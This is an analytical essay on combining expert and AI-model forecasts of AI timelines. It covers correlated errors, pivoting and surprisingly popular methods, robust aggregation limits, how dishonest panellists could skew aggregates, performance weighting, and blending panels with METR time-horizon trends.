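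Aitchison and colleagues measured how similar the forecasts were, but accurate forecasters will produce similar forecasts anyway. It is more informative to look at how much worse the best team scores when each model is banned, because that also depends on the outcomes. However, they chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it and gave no confidence intervals, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

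Multiple-choice tests avoid some of these difficulties, because two models that are both wrong can still choose different answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 90% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98%. Some wrong options are tempting enough that even unrelated models would agree on them. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models give more similar answers, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If that continues, AI forecasters could become more redundant as they improve.

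The largest recent experiment used estimates instead of forecasts. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small models to 529 questions asking for rough estimates of quantities. Thirty answers from the same model were worth about 1.1 independent ones, and averaging them typically reduced the error by 1.7%. Errors from two different models correlated at 0.59, so any number of such models is worth at most 1.7 independent ones.

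Every error here is also calculated from the true answer, so the coin-toss problem could arise again. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked for a similar problem by removing the part of each model's error that rose or fell with the size of the true answer. The models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69, which is fairly strong evidence of shared mistakes, at least for small models on this kind of question.

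### Why agreement proves neither truth nor collusion

The models in that experiment gave those answers without communicating. Their errors matched anyway, perhaps because they had learned from similar text, so matching errors are not a sign of coordination. Fortuna and Bertalanič then let teams of models read each other's answers and revise them. The spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the error its members shared hardly changed. The final answers were therefore nearly unanimous, but their agreement was almost no evidence that they were right.

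Panel members who all give dates close to 2035 may have seen the same good evidence, made the same mistake, followed the same respected colleague or agreed on the date beforehand. How much their agreement should raise suspicion of collusion depends on how much more often it would occur with collusion than without. Suppose colluding forecasters would agree this closely 90% of the time, and honest ones who read the same reports would do so 80% of the time. An organiser who began with a 1% suspicion of collusion should then raise it to about 1.1%. Disagreement is also weak evidence against collusion, because forecasters who have agreed to push a date back by ten years can each add ten years to their own honest answer and leave the spread unchanged.

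## Correcting for information that experts share

An organiser could correct for shared evidence by working out how much of the experts' answers comes from it. The organiser can't tell this from the forecasts alone, so several methods also involve asking each expert to predict the other experts' answers.

### Why an average gives shared evidence too much weight

Suppose 100 experts estimate the year in which AI will pass some milestone. They have all read the same reports, which on their own point to a year s. Expert i also has private evidence, such as experience with an unreleased system, which on its own points to a year tᵢ. A sensible expert mixes the two:

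own estimate: fᵢ = (1 − w)s + wtᵢ

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when private evidence is more informative than the reports. If the errors in the private evidence are unrelated, they cancel in a large panel, and the average of the tᵢ comes close to the true year θ. The average of the experts' own estimates is then

f̄ = (1 − w)s + wθ

If the reports point to s = 2042, the true year is θ = 2030 and w = ½, the experts' average is 2036. Its error is (1 − w)(s − θ), or six years, regardless of the number of experts. This is one source of the shared error that keeps the effective number of experts low.

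Somebody who could see all the evidence would come much closer. With w = ½, the reports are as informative as one expert's private evidence, so they are one of 101 equally good sources. They should get a weight of 1/101, which would give an answer very close to 2030. The average gives them a weight of ½, because all 100 experts have already included them, and gives each expert's private evidence only 1/200. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* argues that overcounting shared information only partly explains why averages do poorly, because any weighted average has to trade off overcounting shared information against under-representing private information.

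### Pivoting

In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) proposed asking each expert for their own estimate and the average estimate they expect from the others.

Expert i knows what the reports say but not what private evidence the others have. Since that evidence should point towards the truth, the expert's best guess about it is their own estimate of the truth, fᵢ. So the average they expect from the others is

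gᵢ = (1 − w)s + wfᵢ

Averaging over the panel gives ḡ = (1 − w)s + wf̄. In the example, this is halfway between 2042 and 2036, or 2039. The expected average is always closer to the shared evidence than the actual average is, so the gap between them shows which way the shared evidence is pulling. Combining the formulas for f̄ and ḡ gives the true year:

θ = f̄ + (f̄ − ḡ)/w

With w = ½, this is 2036 − 3/½ = 2030, which is correct. Palley and Soll call the method pivoting, because it moves the average away from what people expected it to be. It amounts to extremizing away from the shared estimate s by a factor of 1/w, except that the organiser infers the direction from the experts' answers instead of guessing a prior.

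The organiser still doesn't know w. The same two averages, 2036 and 2039, would imply 2032 if w were ¾ and 2024 if it were ¼. But w can't be more than 1, so the correction should be at least as large as the gap itself. Palley and Soll therefore suggest a cautious version, the minimal pivot:

minimal pivot = f̄ + (f̄ − ḡ) = 2f̄ − ḡ = 2 × 2036 − 2039 = 2033

Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, asked how much further an organiser could safely go. If the correction is ψ times the gap, the error that remains in a large panel is

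(1 − w)(1 − ψw)(s − θ)

The plain average has the same error without the factor 1 − ψw. The correction therefore doesn't increase the error as long as 1 − ψw is between −1 and 1, which holds for every possible w only if ψ is at most 2. Setting ψ = 2 gives what Rilling calls the neutral pivot, 3f̄ − 2ḡ, which is 2030 in the example. If some experts have no private evidence, the same argument works with w multiplied by the share who have some.

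Rilling compared these rules on data from twelve earlier experiments. In the coin experiments, people estimated how often a biased coin would land heads after seeing flips shown to everyone and, in many cases, further flips shown to only some people. The table shows how much each rule reduced the typical error (the root mean squared error) compared with the plain average.

| Task | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
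|---|---|---|
| Coins, everyone has private flips | 29% | 30% |
| Coins, some people have private flips | 16% | 27% |
| Coins, some people share the same extra flips | 8% | 8% |
| Grocery prices | 7% | 13% |
| Calories in pictured food | 5% | 9% |
| General knowledge, five sets | 4–14% | 8–25% |
| College basketball, last 16 | 2% | 3% |
| College basketball, last 64 | 1% | 1% |

Both rules beat the average every time. The gains were smallest for the basketball games, the only tasks about the results of events. Those gains may understate the benefit, since luck decides many games and no rule can remove that part of the error. In nine of the twelve experiments, the best correction in hindsight was more than twice the gap, so even the neutral pivot usually corrected too little. The neutral pivot did badly in groups of about five, where it multiplies chance errors in the two averages.

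The derivation also assumes that the gap comes from private evidence. The experts in the example misjudge each other's forecasts by three years on average, which could happen for other reasons. For example, most AI researchers might believe that their colleagues are slow to accept how fast the field is moving. Each would then expect the others to give later dates, and pivoting would produce an earlier date even though nobody has private evidence. Conversely, people who assume that everybody agrees with them give the same number for their own forecast and for their prediction of others' forecasts, which shrinks the correction.

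Pivoting also can't reliably remove a bias people start with. In the coin experiments, Palley and Soll found that both answers drifted towards 50%, probably because some participants started out believing that coins are fair. The minimal pivot helped least with the most heavily biased coins.

Participants could answer the second question by copying the latest published aggregate, such as one from Metaculus or LEAP. Their answers would then be little help in working out what evidence the experts share. An organiser would do better to ask both questions before showing anyone a result, preferably for a forecasting question that is new to the panel.

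### The surprisingly popular answer

A related method, for questions with a fixed set of answers, asks people to answer and to predict how others will answer, then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because they knew that it is a large and historic city. The minority who knew that the capital is Harrisburg also knew that many people would get it wrong, so "no" was more popular than people had predicted.

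Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People know these two figures but not which situation they are in, so their predictions of the yes vote fall between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%. "Yes" is less popular than predicted, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, even though it lost the vote.

Asking people how confident they are can't replace asking them to predict how others will answer. Prelec and colleagues constructed two yes-or-no questions on which ideal reasoners would give the same votes and confidences. On both, two thirds say yes with 67% confidence and one third say no with 83% confidence, but the right answer is no to the first question and yes to the second. Only the predictions distinguish the two questions. People expect an average of 81% to say yes to the first and 42% to the second. The actual share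 is 67% both times, so yes is surprisingly unpopular on the first question and surprisingly popular on the second.

The experiments covered 490 items: US state capitals (put to three groups), trivia, photographs of skin lesions that 25 dermatologists classified as benign or malignant, and the prices of 90 artworks, which art professionals and students judged separately. Overall, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21% less often than the majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for trivia. On the 290 items where people also stated their confidence, the method made 24% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

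The judges in the art study all knew that most artworks are cheap, so each leaned towards a low price, and the majority vote counted that shared knowledge once per judge. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly pricing it above $30,000, while the panel's majority did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method could class a work as expensive with only about a quarter of the votes.

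These percentages probably overstate how well the method would work elsewhere. The capitals questions all named a state's largest city, where common knowledge misleads, and the team chose trivia questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half of them. None of the studies asked about future events. Prelec and colleagues point out that the method can only find the answer that best fits the evidence people have, and that this evidence may be misleading. The method also returns an answer rather than a probability, so for AI timelines an organiser would have to ask about one year at a time ("by 2035, yes or no?").

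### What an organiser can guarantee without knowing the overlap

Pivoting relies on a particular model of who knows what. Researchers in robust forecast aggregation study how well an organiser can do in the worst case, when the experts are honest and reason perfectly but the organiser doesn't know how their evidence fits together. They usually measure this by regret, which is how much worse the organiser's expected Brier score could be than that of somebody who has all the evidence and understands it. Always forecasting 50% has a regret of 0.25.

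Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, proved that no rule can guarantee anything better if the experts' evidence can overlap or interact in any way. Suppose two experts each see one coin toss, and the event happens if the tosses differ. Each expert honestly says 50%, so the organiser must also say 50%, even though the two tosses together determine whether the event happens.

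Assumptions about the experts' evidence allow much lower regret. If one expert knows everything the other knows and more, but the organiser can't tell which one, the best possible regret is 0.0225, compared with 0.0625 for the plain average. With two experts who have independent clues, a regret of about 0.023 is achievable, but with many independent experts the best guarantee rises back towards 0.25.

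The correct way to combine forecasts depends on the prior, which the organiser doesn't know. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two weather forecasters with independent evidence who both say 50%. If the prior chance of rain was 30%, both have seen signs of rain, and the correct combined forecast is 70%. If the prior was 70%, the correct forecast is 30%. Ten such forecasters would imply a chance above 99.9% with the first prior and below 0.1% with the second, so even with more experts, the organiser can't tell which forecast is right without knowing the prior.

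In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) instead assumed, roughly, that each additional expert's evidence adds less the more evidence the organiser already has. They measured the share of the ideal improvement over the prior that a rule is guaranteed to achieve.

| Experts | One at random | Plain average | Best possible without the prior | Average, extremized away from the prior |
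|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 71% | 76% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 36% | 41% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 27% | 31% |

So an organiser who has only the forecasts can hardly improve on averaging them, but one who also knows the prior can. The best guarantee comes from extremizing by a factor that approaches √3, or about 1.7, as the panel grows. If 2042 were the prior in the earlier example, this would move 2036 to about 2032. The guarantees are for the worst case, and they shrink as the panel grows. For 100 experts, the guarantee for extremizing is under 3%. A real panel should normally do far better, but nobody can promise that from the forecasts alone.

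### What a second question adds

Kong (2024), in *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation*, measured how much it helps to ask each forecaster what they expect the others to forecast. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and expects the second to say 30%, while the second says 30% and expects the first to say the same. If one of them knows everything the other does, it must be the first, so the organiser should use 70%, and the regret falls to zero. For two forecasters with independent clues, regret falls from at least 0.0225 to below 0.003, even if they also share a piece of evidence. With very many independent forecasters, regret falls to zero because their answers reveal the prior.

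These gains also depend on assumptions about how the experts' evidence is correlated. Pan, Chen and Kong (2023), in *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information*, studied two experts who each recommend one of two actions and predict the other's recommendation. When the experts' evidence could be correlated in any way, no method of using the predictions gave a better guarantee than always following the first expert.

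Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025), in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, worked out how many questions an organiser needs to ask. In their simplest case, the quantity to forecast is a sum. Every expert knows one common term and one private term, expects the terms they don't know to be zero, and reports the total of the two they know. If the organiser also asks one expert to predict another's report, the answer is the common term. Subtracting it from every report gives all the private terms, so one extra question is enough to recover everything the experts know.

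Real experts share some evidence with everyone, some with a few colleagues and some with a single co-author. If any subset of n experts can share its own piece of evidence, an organiser who asks d questions in total can miss a share 1 − d/n of the available improvement in the worst case, or 90% with 100 experts and ten questions. A hundred well-chosen questions would be enough, but they can require long chains of reasoning, such as "what does Ana expect Ben to expect Chloe to say?". Shorter chains can still give good results if the organiser asks more questions, but the length needed grows somewhat faster than the square root of the number of experts. For a panel of 100, that suggests chains of ten people or more, and few experts could answer such questions sensibly.

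*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) refines these limits for two experts with independent clues about an underlying situation. The situation makes the event more or less likely but doesn't determine it, and the organiser doesn't know how likely the event is in each situation. A simple rule that combines log odds has a regret of at most 0.0255, and no rule can guarantee less than 0.0234. When the experts' information can overlap without restriction, the limit is still 0.25, even if the organiser knows how often each expert gives each forecast.

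*Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) instead combines experts into a new forecaster that stays calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. The method requires knowing what each expert would forecast in every possible situation. A hospital might estimate that from years of patient records, but nobody has comparable records for AGI forecasts.

### What a dishonest group can do to the second question

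All these results assume that experts answer both questions honestly. Suppose 10 of the 100 experts in the earlier example want a later date. Each adds ten years to their own estimate and subtracts ten years from the average they expect the others to give. The average estimate rises from 2036 to 2037, and the average expectation falls from 2039 to 2038.

| Rule | Honest answers | With ten dishonest experts | Shift |
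|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2036 | 2037 | 1 year |
| Minimal pivot | 2033 | 2036 | 3 years |
| Neutral pivot | 2030 | 2035 | 5 years |
| Full correction, w = ¼ | 2024 | 2033 | 9 years |

The minimal pivot is now back at 2036, so ten people have cancelled the whole correction. In general, if a fraction a of the panel raises its own estimates by x years and lowers its expectations by y years, a correction of ψ times the gap moves by

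shift = a × (x + ψ(x + y))

The more the experts rely on shared evidence, the larger the correction they need, and the more power it gives to anyone who lies.

A group can also report its own forecasts honestly and lie only about what it expects others to forecast. Its members then lose nothing when the organiser scores their forecasts for accuracy, and anyone who inspects those forecasts will find nothing odd. This tactic works better for moving the combined date earlier than for moving it later. To move it later, members have to lower the average they say they expect, and they can't plausibly give one that is already in the past, whereas raising it has no such limit. If ten experts each add 30 years to the average they say they expect, the minimal pivot moves three years earlier, from 2033 to 2030.

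The surprisingly popular method has the same weakness. Suppose 40 of 100 experts say that AI will pass the milestone by 2035, and everyone expects 43% to say so. "Yes" is less popular than predicted, so the method agrees with the majority and returns "no". If ten of the yes-voters instead claim to expect 0%, the average prediction drops to 38.7%, "yes" becomes surprisingly popular, and the method returns "yes" even though no one has changed their vote. Prelec and colleagues warned about such dishonestly low predictions and suggested discouraging them with the Bayesian truth serum, a payment rule that rewards accurate predictions and surprisingly common answers.

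The organiser can at least score the second answer quickly. Nobody will know for years whether 2036 was a good forecast, but each expert's prediction of the panel's average can be checked on the day the survey closes. Frongillo and colleagues show that payments of this kind can make honesty the only equilibrium, meaning the only situation in which no expert could expect to earn more by changing their own answers. But that result applies to experts who act alone and care only about the payment. It doesn't rule out manipulation by a group that changes its answers together, or by one whose outside stake is worth more than the prize.

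Discarding inaccurate predictions would not fully solve the problem either, because the honest experts' predictions were also wrong. They expected an average of 2039 when it was actually 2036, and pivoting uses that three-year error to make its correction. A filter strict enough to catch a group that lies by only a few years would also remove the honest errors that pivoting needs.

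## Anchoring forecasts to track records and measured trends

Asking experts to predict each other's answers gives a dishonest group a second answer to falsify. An organiser can instead anchor the aggregate to evidence that no panellist controls, such as each expert's past accuracy or the rate at which AI has been improving on a fixed set of tasks. Psychologists also use "anchoring" for a bias in which people who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay too close to it. AI surveys can involve both kinds of anchoring, because organisers often print the latest measurement in the question.

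### When the question contains an old number

AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents. One question was about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, and it listed the current figure as $4.7 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the results.

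The $4.7 billion baseline was out of date because it relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total for OpenAI and Anthropic at about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline, and the same multiple of $6.4 billion is about $22 billion. Epoch AI's own estimate of the corrected forecast is lower, at $19.2 billion, because many respondents who explained their answers expected revenue to double or triple. Either way, a current baseline would have removed only part of the error, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold, which hardly anyone expected.

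Psychologists use "anchoring" to mean a bias in which even an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates toward it, which is different from multiplying a number you trust by a plausible growth rate. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported spinning a wheel, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, before asking people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. We can't tell from the AI Digest survey how much anchoring affected its forecasts, because it didn't randomly give respondents different baselines. Metaculus' *OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues* (2025) put the same question to forecasters that February and got a median of $18.2 billion, but from only nine people.

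A forecast that starts from an outdated baseline can still be too high. Some respondents started from a score of 55% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, although OpenAI's o3 model reached 71.7% while the survey was open. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, but the best score by then was 80.9%.

Still, whoever writes the question can probably shift the whole panel's forecasts by choosing which accurate baseline figure to include. An organiser can reduce this influence by dating the figure and showing several earlier ones. The organiser could also vary the baseline randomly among forecasters, as ESPAI varies its wording, to measure how much it affects their forecasts.

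### Weighting experts by their test scores

The best-known way to weight experts by performance is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Experts answer the real questions and some test questions, whose answers the organiser knows but they don't. For each question they give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

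Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 20 test questions. The table shows how often the truth fell in each range.

| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| Ana | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Ben | 1 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 0.10 |

To get the calibration score, the organiser first measures the mismatch between the observed shares sᵢ and the expected shares pᵢ:

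mismatch = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. (With N test questions, 2N times the mismatch roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.) Ben's mismatch is 0.156, which gives a score of about 0.1.

A second score, for information, rewards narrow ranges. It measures how concentrated an expert's answers are compared with a flat distribution over all the plausible values. The weight is the product of the two:

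weight ∝ calibration × information

If Ben's information score is 2 and Ana's is 1, Ana gets 83% of the weight and Ben 17%. Narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration, because calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands, while information scores rarely differ by more than a small factor. Experts who score below a cut-off get no weight, and the organiser usually picks the cut-off that gives the combined forecast its best score on the test questions.

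Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies. Performance weights scored higher in 32 studies when tested on the same questions used to set the weights. When Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the test questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights scored higher in 26 of 33. This is good evidence of an advantage, though Cooke devised the measure and most of the gain came from narrower ranges. Equal weights did better on calibration alone. In 2008, Robert Clemen ran a similar check on 14 earlier studies and found no clear advantage.

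Performance weights reduce the influence of participants who answer carelessly or have always let their wishes guide their forecasts. They protect much less against a patient manipulator, who can answer every test question honestly, earn a large weight and then lie about AGI. If Ana did this and shifted her whole forecast by ten years, the weighted average would move by 8.3 years, compared with five under equal weights.

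### How AI forecasters have scored

For AI, the natural test questions are about near-term results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring AI systems. The XPT included several in 2022. The table shows the probabilities its two groups gave to the actual outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
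| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But forecast errors can be correlated across questions, just as they can across experts, and one surprise, the speed at which language models improved, probably explains most of these results. Counted as a single test, the results favour the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

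Across all 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. The experts' optimism about technology made their climate forecasts less accurate. For 2024, the median domain expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. An organiser who weighted people by their overall scores would therefore have given the two groups about the same weight, while weighting them by the AI questions alone would have strongly favoured the experts on the basis of four related outcomes.

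Other tests rank the groups differently again. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated benchmark progress the most. They did so again in the second year, though machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by then. The Metaculus crowd was among the best calibrated.

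The AI Digest respondents did better on benchmarks, with forecasts only about a year ahead.

| Measure | Latest value in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
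| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Most of the benchmark forecasts were close. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores that would make their models look dangerous. The revenue forecast was about half the true figure, even though the respondents had unusually short timelines. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans.

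LEAP's experts made a larger error in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the panel's fourth survey, which asked experts to predict the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast.

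That sounds worse than it was. A reader's comment under the article points out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The previous best models had each solved one, and three between them. Each problem changes a score by nearly seven percentage points, so an organiser shouldn't rank forecasters on a result like this alone.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

Weighting by track record is only useful for AGI timelines if people who forecast well over one or two years also forecast well over twenty. Nobody can test this yet, but the Forecasting Research Institute did compare XPT participants' short-run accuracy with their views about long-run risks. Every correlation was close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Weighting by short-run accuracy would therefore not have moved the long-run forecasts consistently in either direction.

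This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The long-run questions were about catastrophes rather than AGI dates, few of the resolved questions concerned AI, and luck in the short-run scores would hide a modest link. But the AI Digest survey gave a similar result on AI itself. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later. (The second group did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance.)

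One reason is that two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about whether higher scores bring AGI closer. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Short-range benchmark questions can't settle this part of their disagreement.

Forecasts from people with good track records can also become outdated within weeks. Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 AI Digest respondents, published forecasts for the coming year on 14 January 2026. A month later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her software engineering forecasts already looked much too conservative.

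### Blending a panel with a trend

The XPT also compared people with a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did worse than the algorithm, and even the median of all participants showed no sign of beating it. This was partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. Still, it suggests giving the trend a fixed share w of the final forecast:

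blend = w × trend + (1 − w) × panel

Suppose the panel says 2040, the trend points to 2034 and w is 0.4. The blend is 2037.6. If a group now pushes the panel's answer five years later, to 2045, the blend becomes 2040.6, so it has moved by three years. For a shift of any size D, the trend's contribution stays the same and the change is

change in blend = (1 − w) × D

Blending works even if the organiser doesn't detect the group, but it only scales the shift down. A group that knows w and wants to move the blend by five years can aim to move the panel by 8.3 years, and nothing prevents this if the panel's answer is a mean of dates.

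How large should w be? If the panel's typical error is P years, the trend's is T years and the correlation between the two errors is r, the most accurate blend has

w = (P² − rPT) / (P² + T² − 2rPT)

If P = 4 and T = 6 and the errors are unrelated, the trend's weight w should be 31%. But most panellists have seen the trend and already allowed for it, so the errors will be related. With a correlation of r = 0.5, w falls to 14%, because adding the trend again mostly counts shared information twice.

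An organiser worried about manipulation might reasonably give the trend more weight than that. In this example, raising w from 14% to 40% increases the typical error only slightly, from 3.9 to 4.2 years, and a 40% weight reduces any coordinated shift by 40%. However, nobody knows the real values of P, T and r for AGI, so the actual increase in error is unknown.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

The trend that AI forecasters cite most often is METR's time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long each of its tasks, mostly in software, takes a skilled human. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it should succeed four times in five. METR's *Impact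 of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the link between them:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

Here β measures how steeply success falls with task length. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a sixteenth if β is 0.5. Comparing one model's 50% horizon with another's 80% horizon can therefore show a large rise or fall even when the two models perform equally well.

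In LEAP's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest 80% horizon by the end of the year. The median was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The jump from 1.5 hours while the survey was open came when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. (Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the same model at 4 hours, which would be above all three medians.)

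The experts' answer almost exactly matches the old trend. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors at METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR says the 80% trend is very similar. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, a seven-month doubling time gives 3.4 hours at the end of December. The match may be a coincidence, but if panellists did extrapolate this way, both their inputs were out of date. The 1.5-hour figure didn't include the strongest model, and the trend had sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

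The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), again found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours. That figure isn't directly comparable with LEAP's 3.4 hours because it is a 50% horizon on a new, harder set of tasks. A fairer comparison starts from the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May. That horizon would have reached about 6 hours by 20 November if it doubled every seven months, or about 11 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. The LEAP medians were therefore probably too low by a factor of between two and three.

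The same survey asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Even the old trend, which doubles every seven months, reaches eight hours in September 2027 when started from 1.5 hours. Blending any group's median forecast with the trend would have made it earlier, and this time the superforecasters were closer to the trend than the experts were.

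A trend's reliability depends on its measurements. METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable on its earlier set of tasks, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already noted that the set contained few tasks the newest models couldn't do. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size moves the date of a milestone by only about four months.

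However, a tenfold increase in task length may be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. A straight line through both periods could mislead anyone who extends it.

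Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on real work, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Naam argues that this gap is growing. Even if it stayed at tenfold, real work would lag the benchmark by about a year at the current pace. Panellists can't control the benchmark trend, but AI companies can influence it by tuning their models to a popular benchmark.

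### When the trend breaks

The blend shrinks honest changes to the panel's forecast by the same proportion as dishonest ones. If panellists learn that progress has sped up and honestly move their median from 2040 to 2034, a blend with w = 0.5 moves by three years instead of six.

The trend will eventually reflect the change, but slowly. Suppose an organiser fits a straight line to the last two years of evenly spaced measurements (on a logarithmic scale) and the pace of progress suddenly doubles. After six months, the slope of the fitted line reflects only 16% of the increase in pace, and after a year it reflects half. Fitting the line to a shorter period would make it react sooner but would give a single unusual model more influence.

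A forecast anchored to a measured trend can miss a sudden improvement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes how OpenAI's measure of how well its base models predict text barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved enormously by GPT-6.2. Someone extending the flat trend at the end of 2025 would have forecast almost no progress. Mowshowitz thinks it possible but unlikely that the pattern comes from the way OpenAI measured it.

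The other case is Anthropic, where METR researchers concluded after 11 weeks that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They also concluded that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. A panellist with inside knowledge might well have forecast it, and a blend would have discounted that forecast as much as a manipulator's.

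Outsiders would also have struggled to tell the two apart. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much".

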